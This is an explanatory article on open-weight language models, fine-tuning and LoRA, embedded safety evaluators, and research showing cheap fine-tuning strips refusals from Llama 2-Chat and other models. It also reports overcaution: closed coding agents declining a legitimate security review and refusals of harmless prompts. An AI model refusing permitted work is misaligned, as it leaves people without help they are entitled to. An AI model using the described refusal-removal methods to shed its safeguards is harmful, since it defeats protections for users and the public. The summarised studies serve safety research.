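# Open-Weight Language Models as Research Tools, and the Risks of Uncensored Versions

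## What are open-weight models, fine-tuning and scaffolding?

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the parameters it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama 2, Alibaba's Qwen family and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of the models behind them private, so customers can use those models only over the internet. Researchers download open-weight models to train them further and connect them to tools, partly to build useful things and partly to learn how someone could misuse them. The same access lets anyone remove a model's refusals, the replies in which it declines requests that its developer trained it to treat as harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have trained thousands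 of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

### Weights, base models and chat models

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the input and runs the function again, repeating these steps to produce a longer passage. The weights are the numbers inside the function that determine how much each part of the input affects the result. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. They are stored as an ordinary file that people can copy.

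Training sets a model's weights automatically. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since the web contains many lists of questions. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

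A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Training it to decline is called safety training, and it adjusts the model's weights so that a refusal becomes the most probable continuation of certain requests. Those weights are in the same file as the ones that let the model write French or do arithmetic, and no separate program inside the model checks requests and blocks them. Companies often run separate filters around a model as well, but someone who downloads the weights can leave those filters out.

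### Downloading a model and renting one

Most people use language models through a company's website, app, or API (application programming interface), which lets other software send text to the company's computers and get a reply. The company sees the traffic, can ban users, and can change the model quickly. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot roll back downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

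In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from API-only access to open weights. When Willison tried the model on 23 October, it was available only through an API, and Moonshot was promising the weights by 4 November (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The full weights were out by 27 November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Until the release, Moonshot could have patched the model for everyone or withdrawn it, but it cannot do either to copies on other people's machines.

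Newspapers and companies often call open-weight models "open source", a phrase that in AI mostly means open weights, as People's Daily explains. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses the term more strictly, for models that also come with their training data and code so that others can replicate them. Its examples include Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, while Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because they come with much of their data but not all. Few prominent models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) adds to the confusion by using "fully open" for any model with an approved open-source licence.

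The weights matter most for misuse, because a person needs them to repurpose a model. Licences offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

### The release of Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, according to the company's research page (Martin, Stone and colleagues, 2023). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full technical account. Meta published a base model and a chat model in each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). It also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it lacked time to red-team it, which means having people attack the model to find its faults.

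Pretraining used over two trillion tokens of publicly available text and took 3.3 million hours of processor time across the four model sizes. Any university could download the resulting models, though few could repeat the training. Meta left out some sites known for personal information but deliberately did little other filtering, and about 0.2% of the English documents it checked scored as likely toxic. A base model trained on text that includes hate speech is more useful for detecting it, and Touvron and colleagues found that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples in later safety training. However, the base models come with no safety training, and Meta told users to add their own before deploying them.

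Llama 2-Chat began with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators wrote 27,540 prompts and model answers, and Meta trained the model to imitate them. Then came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared pairs of replies, over 1.4 million pairs in all, and Meta used their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score *r*. Training the reward model means making this quantity small:

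−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the reply the annotator chose, *y*₂ is the one the annotator rejected, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises above the other's. Meta then trained the chat model to produce replies with high scores. It built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful in a narrow sense but unsafe.

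The refusals came from the safety half of this work. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, along with safe answers to them, and Meta switched to RLHF after only a few thousand of these demonstrations. More than 350 people red-teamed successive versions. On the 7B model, the number of prompts each person found per hour that drew out a violating reply fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta tested the models in English and by its own content standards, which Touvron and colleagues concede probably favoured Llama 2-Chat in comparisons with other models.

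Meta also trained six versions of the base model with 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, keeping the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples in each. Safety scores rose steeply as safety data was added, while average helpfulness stayed flat. The scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be, but they do suggest that a developer can change how often a model refuses without much effect on the rest of its behavior. With more safety data, the model also refused harmless requests more often. These refusals were rare on ordinary prompts (about 0.05% with all the safety data) but much more common on a set of 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

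Llama 2 became popular among researchers for mostly practical reasons. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that it permitted commercial use, unlike the first Llama. Researchers could choose a size that suited their task. The matched base and chat versions also made it easy to compare a model before and after chat training, and *Characteristic AI Agents via Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two 7B versions. Meta's paper was unusually detailed at a time when, according to the newsletter Interconnects, research sharing had reached a low. The model also performed well. SemiAnalysis calls the 70B version the first open model that approached the frontier, which is fair for general knowledge but overstates its programming ability. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, it solved 29.9%, compared with GPT-4's 67.0%.

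### What researchers use now

By late 2026 Llama 2 is a poor guide to what open-weight models can do. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks which models people have used most, measured by downloads and by derivatives, the adapted versions that people build on a model and share. In 2023 the usual choices were the first two Llamas and the early models of the French company Mistral, which accounted for 57% of new derivatives that December. Llama 3, released in April 2024, raised Meta's share to 44% by August. After Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen moved far ahead of the others, and by February 2026 it had 69% of new derivatives, compared with 11% for Meta. DeepSeek leads only among the largest models, those above 250 billion parameters, where it has 47% of downloads.

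Two Chinese model families, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, have joined Qwen and DeepSeek among the most important open-weight families. The American ones include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron and a newcomer, Amazon's Ergo, which Lambert (2026) discussed in *Podcast #21* in December. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026.

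Popularity figures can be unreliable. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 151,448 in its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes. Even the lower figure is 4.7 times the number for Llama. Some people still use Llama 2. Its 7B base model had 31.2 million downloads as of May 2026 in Lambert and Brand's data, though download totals include some by automated software. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) also included it in work on identifying the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

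### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples of what it should produce. This adjusts the model's weights in the same way as the original training. The model already has its grammar and general knowledge, so the examples only have to supply what is new. A hospital might use anonymised discharge notes so that the model learns the staff's abbreviations and layout. The chatbot Vicuna v1.5 is Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) describes a wave of small chatbots like this that matched much larger ones on particular tasks.

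Adjusting all seven billion weights of even a small model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one of these, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin matrices: *B*, with 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A*, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model then computes with

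*W* + *BA*

The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so it can be added to *W* entry by entry, but *A* and *B* together hold only 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as *W*. However, *BA* can change *W* in at most eight independent directions, a limit that the term "low-rank" describes. That is enough for many tasks, because the adjustment is simple compared with everything the model learned in pretraining. The trained *A* and *B* are stored in a small file called an adapter, which people can share without the model it modifies.

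Nothing in the procedure depends on what the examples teach. Fine-tuning can also wear away a model's refusals, sometimes when nobody meant it to.

### Uncensored, helpful-only and base models

People often group together three kinds of model that rarely refuse. An uncensored model, in the usual sense, is made by someone outside the company that developed the original, either by changing a chat model until it stops declining requests or by training a base model to be an assistant on examples that contain no refusals. A helpful-only model is made by the developer, who trains it to follow instructions but not to refuse, and keeps it in-house for testing. The Llama 2 variant trained with 0% of the safety data was close to this. A base model has not been trained to refuse, to help or to be polite. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, the 70B Llama 2 base model produced toxic text 24.6% of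 the time, compared with 0.01% for its chat version.

Confusing uncensored, base and helpful-only models leads to bad inferences. An uncensored model may fail at a dangerous task because removing its refusals damaged it, and a base model may fail because it continued the prompt as text instead of responding to it as a request. A helpful-only model avoids both problems, but researchers outside the company that developed it seldom get to use it.

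### One bug, from base model to agent

Suppose a short program averages a list of test scores and crashes whenever the list is empty because it divides by zero. A programmer pastes the code into a base model and adds "this crashes, please fix it". The model might continue with a fix, or just as easily with a second forum user complaining about the same crash. The programmer will do better to end the text with the heading "Corrected version", which working code would naturally follow.

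A chat model needs no such trick. It explains the division by zero and returns a corrected function, but it has not run any code, so if the correction is wrong, the programmer finds out later. A model fine-tuned on one company's past bug reports and accepted repairs also returns only text, but the text follows that company's conventions. Its corrected function might raise the company's standard error message where the chat model's version returned zero, and it might add the test that the company's reviewers require.

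An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps. The agent can use exactly the same weights as the chat model. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. This lets the agent run the program, read the error, open the file, make the change and run the tests. It may then trace the empty list to a different file, where a faulty filter throws out every score with a decimal point, and fix it there. The chat model could not have found that fault because the programmer never pasted in the second file.

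Touvron and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2023, when Llama 2-Chat used several tools in sequence though nobody had trained it to use any. Open-weight agents have improved a lot since then. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same scaffold, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

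## Why do researchers use models they can download?

A closed model, reached through an API, might well repair the crashing program from the last example better than a downloaded one. But its developer decides which version answers, shows none of the calculations behind the answer and can block the request. Researchers download a model when they need that control and access themselves. Stephen Casper of MIT mostly works on making safeguards harder to remove. Yet Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk largely about the dangers of open weights, said the benefit of the safety research they enable is hard to overstate.

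### Copies that stay the same

A company can change a closed model between experiments, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Downloaded weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so a second research group can run them on the same prompts years later and get the same probabilities for every token, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

Research groups have used downloadable weights to correct each other's findings. People who design safeguards to survive fine-tuning often report that theirs withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues compared those reports with tests by other groups, including teams led by Łucki and by Che in 2025, and found that the best safeguards held for only several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the safeguards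 clearly did worse in the outside tests. The other groups could run those tests only because they had the weights.

### Looking inside a model

When researchers run a model on their own machine, they can record its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. An API usually returns only the finished text. Researchers can search the activations for a pattern that appears whenever, say, the model is about to correct its own mistake. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether corrections become more or less common. If they do, that is much better evidence that the pattern causes corrections than the text alone could give.

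For a long time, outside researchers mostly had to work with models well behind the best. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Casper and colleagues credit that release with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, citing work by Goodfire and by Zhou and colleagues. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, trained a second network to separate R1's activations into parts that people can interpret. Zhou's team tested R1 with harmful requests and found that its written reasoning was a greater safety concern than its final answers. Anyone who runs R1 can read that reasoning in full, whereas OpenAI gives outside testers the raw reasoning of its models by special agreement.

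The weights are useful even when nobody runs the model. Horwitz and colleagues worked out family trees of models from their weights alone. This technique could help identify which model a modified version came from when its maker has not said.

### Retraining, cost and private data

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues left text about biological threats out of a model's pretraining data, then tried to teach it the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Casper, who worked on the study, said that filtering the data improved resistance to tampering about tenfold compared with earlier methods that developers apply after pretraining. The researchers needed the weights for this test because they had to train the model for thousands of steps on text that a provider should reject.

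Companies sell fine-tuning of some closed models through APIs, and several research groups have used these services to weaken those models' safeguards. However, the provider chooses which models and training methods to offer, sees the data, and can reject a job.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model can also take little computing time. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked problems in 26 minutes, using 16 processors. The model became much better at competition mathematics when they also made it reason for longer. Casper and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a model can do considerably more than its developer's standard tests suggest.

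A hospital that wants to sort its discharge notes may choose a downloaded model for privacy. An API would require it to send patients' records to another company, which the law or its own rules may forbid. It can run a downloaded model on a machine with no internet connection. A small model can also save money, because it needs only one good graphics card and the hospital pays for electricity instead of for each token. The largest open-weight models need a server full of such cards, so the savings mostly come from smaller ones.

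### When refusals block legitimate work

Some research requires a model to discuss dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' model had little knowledge of biological threats, but when they gave it a textbook or scientific paper on the subject, it could answer questions effectively. If a provider's filter had blocked those questions, the researchers could not have told whether the model was unable to answer or the service had withheld the answer.

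Refusals also disrupt more ordinary work. A model can't check who sent a request or why, so it may refuse to label hate speech for a moderation team or to write a simulated phishing email for staff training. If it refused to label a tenth of the posts in a dataset, those would probably be the worst ones, and the remaining labels would make the dataset look milder than it is.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng ran into this problem in 2026 when his team checked its own software for security flaws (Ng, 2026, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*). The team had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that prepares documents, sends messages and updates calendars. They first tried two closed coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out ways to attack OpenWorker but declined to go beyond a certain point. Claude Code's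 safeguards flagged the request, and the tool tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, running inside OpenWorker. Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2 for the same reason while defending itself against an accidental attack by OpenAI's agents.

Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, since attackers already have agents that look for them. But Anthropic and OpenAI cannot easily tell whether the code belongs to the person asking. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could have uploaded it with the same request. A refusal does little to stop that attacker, though, if a capable open-weight model will review the code, and Ng found two that would. He is not a neutral source, because he campaigns for open models and was promoting his own agent, and he does not say what flaws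 the review found. His account also does not support the case for uncensored models, since he mentions no changes to Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2, which apparently did the work as their developers had released them.

### What the weights leave out

Developers rarely release training data with a model's weights, which limits what researchers can explain. If a model does poorly on questions about viruses, researchers cannot tell from the weights whether the developer removed the relevant text or never collected it. Casper and colleagues note that filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data worked for O'Brien's team, but Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain, they write, because developers' published descriptions often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing they used to filter it.

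Open-weight models also lag behind closed ones in capability. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, while Epoch AI's average for 2026 is about four months. Researchers who study only open-weight models will therefore usually encounter a new ability, or a new kind of misbehavior, after the developers of closed models have.

Findings from downloaded models may not apply to closed systems. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from a downloaded model might fail on a closed service because the company's filters block it, even if the underlying model would have complied. Some findings carry over, as the successful attacks through fine-tuning APIs show. General results about how training works probably transfer better than figures for how often one model complies.

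Researchers can't learn how a company supervises its own models by downloading one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing a closed model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Outsiders can study these risks and procedures only if the company gives them inside access.

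### Vetted access

A company can let approved researchers use models that it does not offer to the public, or see outputs that it normally hides. If those models include a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, researchers can study misuse without first removing refusal training.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, arranged access to unreleased models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. METR's research therefore did not lag behind the frontier. METR also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the assessment window was only four weeks, and access of this kind depends on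 an invitation, so other researchers who doubt the findings cannot download the same models and repeat the tests.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with some of the access that its employees have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) says this access lets evaluators watch a model during training, follow decisions about its use and talk to staff directly. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

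Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples of these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

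The terms were looser for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If other closed developers have sped up as much, a four-month lag now represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did then.

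Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, and on 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland replied that it could not supply the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had objected to this kind of arrangement in September, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an obvious interest in openness, but she is right that a second group cannot repeat a test on evidence it is not allowed to see.

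### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set narrower terms. On 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, each with its own assignment. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether training encourages this.

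Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most precise public account of the conditions. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for further access and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In return, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI turned down and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

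Apollo Research's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the access it has is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that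 assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In 2025, Goodfire could study R1 without DeepSeek's permission and publish whatever it found. At OpenAI, it will examine the internals of models that outsiders cannot download. It plans to publish some of what it learns there, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

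## Why does fine-tuning remove refusals so easily?

Researchers who can't get a developer's helpful-only model can approximate one by training a downloaded chat model further. A modest amount of training removes most of the model's refusals and leaves most of its abilities intact. In 2023 this cost less than $200 for the largest Llama 2-Chat model. It is cheap mainly because of the order in which a model learns things.

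### Knowledge first, refusals last

A model learns chemistry, programming and the style of phishing emails from its pretraining text, before safety training begins. Safety training teaches it to decline certain requests but does not delete this knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that what a model has absorbed is hard to remove, or even to change much. Someone who fine-tunes the model later can make refusals less likely again without having to teach it any chemistry.

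Safety training also uses far less text than pretraining. Meta used roughly 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2. Even if each had been a thousand tokens long, together they would have equaled one twenty-thousandth of the pretraining text.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance explains the fragility. They treat a model as a compressed record of everything it was trained on. Their theory predicts that when new training disturbs this record, the model's fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, just as a weak spring stretches further than a stiff one under the same force. The model's fit to the small safety dataset therefore worsens far more than its fit to the huge pretraining dataset, and the model moves back towards its pretraining behavior. In their experiments, the effect grew with the size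 of the model and the amount of pretraining data. The proof relies on heavy simplifications, such as a vocabulary of only two tokens, so it is better read as a description of a general tendency than as a way to calculate how many refusals a model will lose.

*LIMA* (2023) proposed a broader version of the same idea, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and *LIMA* used just 1,000.

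The hypothesis is too strong as a claim about all later training. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that models kept improving at reasoning tasks with more fine-tuning examples, and that suitable training made them better at using new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Part of the dispute is about definitions, since *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely.

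Refusals, though, are close to the best fit for the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the shallow part of what chat training had changed and added only that part to a base model. This was enough to reproduce the chat model's safety, but the base model still lagged on knowledge-heavy tasks such as school mathematics.

Refusals are also shallow in the sense that they depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the 7B Llama 2-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. After such an opening, the rest of the refusal follows almost automatically, because the base model was already trained on plenty of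 text in which an apology leads to a refusal. Safety training does little to change later tokens because annotators do not naturally write answers that start to help and then refuse, and a model that always opens with an apology rarely produces a bad reply for the reward model to score down. Fine-tuning that disturbs the first few tokens can therefore undo most of the effect of safety training.

### The experiments on Llama 2-Chat

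In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish) reported that fine-tuning had removed nearly all refusals from the 70B chat model. The work used one rented graphics processor and cost less than $200 in total.

Lermen and colleagues measured refusals with two tests. They wrote the first with help from GPT-4. It has 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking, harassment and misinformation. The original model refused 618 of them and the fine-tuned one refused 3. A program counted the refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and a person who then read all the fine-tuned model's replies found one more. A revision the following year gave the figures as 744 and 5 on a test of the same size, so the original model's count is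 rather uncertain, but the fine-tuned model's count barely changed.

The second test was AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions. The original model refused almost all of them, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. In AdvBench, 24 of the instructions are slight variations on one question about building a bomb, and this repetition was one reason the team wrote their own test.

Refusal counts measure only whether a model answers, so a model that had also become less capable could score just as well. The team therefore ran two tests of general ability. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to medicine, and the share the model got right went from 0.62 to 0.63. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of several endings best continues a description of an everyday scene, which tests common sense more than learning. Its score went from 0.82 to 0.83. These gains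 are too small to count as improvements, but neither score fell, as both probably would have if the fine-tuning had damaged the model broadly.

Neither ability test measures the quality of the answers to harmful requests. Answering multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly is very different from giving correct and complete instructions for a dangerous procedure, and the team did not test whether the model could do the latter.

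In a companion study, *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13B chat model, and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 99.03% to 2.11%. They also had a person rate how useful its replies to harmful requests were, and the average fell between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful". This rating reflects one person's impression, and a reader might not notice a wrong step in a reply. Gade and colleagues put the cost of removing the refusals at under $200, compared with about $553,000 for the computing Meta used to train the 13B model. The researchers in both studies kept their modified weights and training data private.

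The two studies share most of their authors, so they are not independent, but other groups had reached similar results. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues on smaller models, and a third group found that refusals could weaken even when nobody was trying to remove them.

### Fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests

A model that stops refusing might have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it might still represent that distinction internally and answer anyway. The refusal count would be the same in both cases, but the second would be much easier to repair.

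In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced much of refusal to a small part of a model's internal activity. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when harmless fine-tuning weakens its refusals. For each of eight chat models, the team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether a request was harmful. They then froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions of the same models. Freezing them was important because a probe retrained on each version might have found the distinction in a form the original model never used.

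In 84 of the 138 versions, fine-tuning increased compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points. Yet at the point where the model finished reading a request, the old probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Slightly later, just before the answer began, the representations of harmful requests had shifted towards those of harmless ones in the versions with weakened refusals, and the probes typically missed 39% of the harmful requests. The shift tended to be larger in versions whose compliance had risen more.

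A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence by swapping internal states between a model before and after harmless fine-tuning. The last stages of the computation largely controlled whether the model refused. The paper's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to recognise harmful content, safety training connects that recognition to a refusal, and fine-tuning breaks the connection.

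They also offer a reason why fine-tuning breaks the connection before the model loses its knowledge. They measured how sharply a model's answers respond to small changes in its weights. For refusals, the most sensitive direction of change in each part of the network accounted for about 49% of the sensitivity they measured, compared with 27% for science questions. An ability that depends on a few directions is easier to disrupt by accident than one spread over many. In their experiments, brief training on harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%.

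The damage was also easy to reverse. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. That phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the fine-tuned models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse.

### Losing refusals by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions, as a business might before launching a product. They then gave each model 330 requests that broke the developers' usage policies and had GPT-4 score the replies. The share of replies that received the worst possible score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the 7B Llama 2-Chat after a single pass through the training examples. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5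 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, so keeping its weights private did not prevent the problem.

A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products may remove the model's refusals without knowing it, and may go on relying on the original developer's safety results. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, give the example of a developer who adapts a model for a school app without realising that the training has also weakened its safeguards. The pupils would then be using a model that nobody had tested after the fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues want providers to warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

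How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals varies widely. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on a narrow task, such as school mathematics or medical exam questions, mostly did not. The mathematics training did badly weaken one model's refusals, however. When the team repeated the same training on the same model and changed only the random starting conditions, the share of harmful requests it answered typically differed by 5 percentage points between runs, and in one case by 26. A company therefore can't safely assume that repeating last month's training will produce a model that behaves the same way.

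Some fine-tuning does little lasting harm to safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models mostly on tasks with checkable answers and tested them after each pass through the data. Safety generally got worse at first and then recovered. By the end, the two 8B models were about as safe as when they started, and one of the smaller models was safer. This roughly matches what Cao and colleagues found for narrow tasks. It also suggests that some studies may exaggerate the damage by testing a model partway through training, before any practitioner would stop.

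Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a flaw in the measurements. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous advice. The automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter contains no dangerous advice. Cao and colleagues guarded against this error by giving their judges a separate label for incoherent replies, and two judges from different model families agreed on 98.7% of the answers they compared.

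Human readers have confirmed that fine-tuning weakens refusals, though sometimes by less than automatic judges indicate. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 17.9% after. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from which model, also found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large. The classifier apparently flagged more answers partly because their style had changed, since it also flagged more of the Korean replies to harmless prompts.

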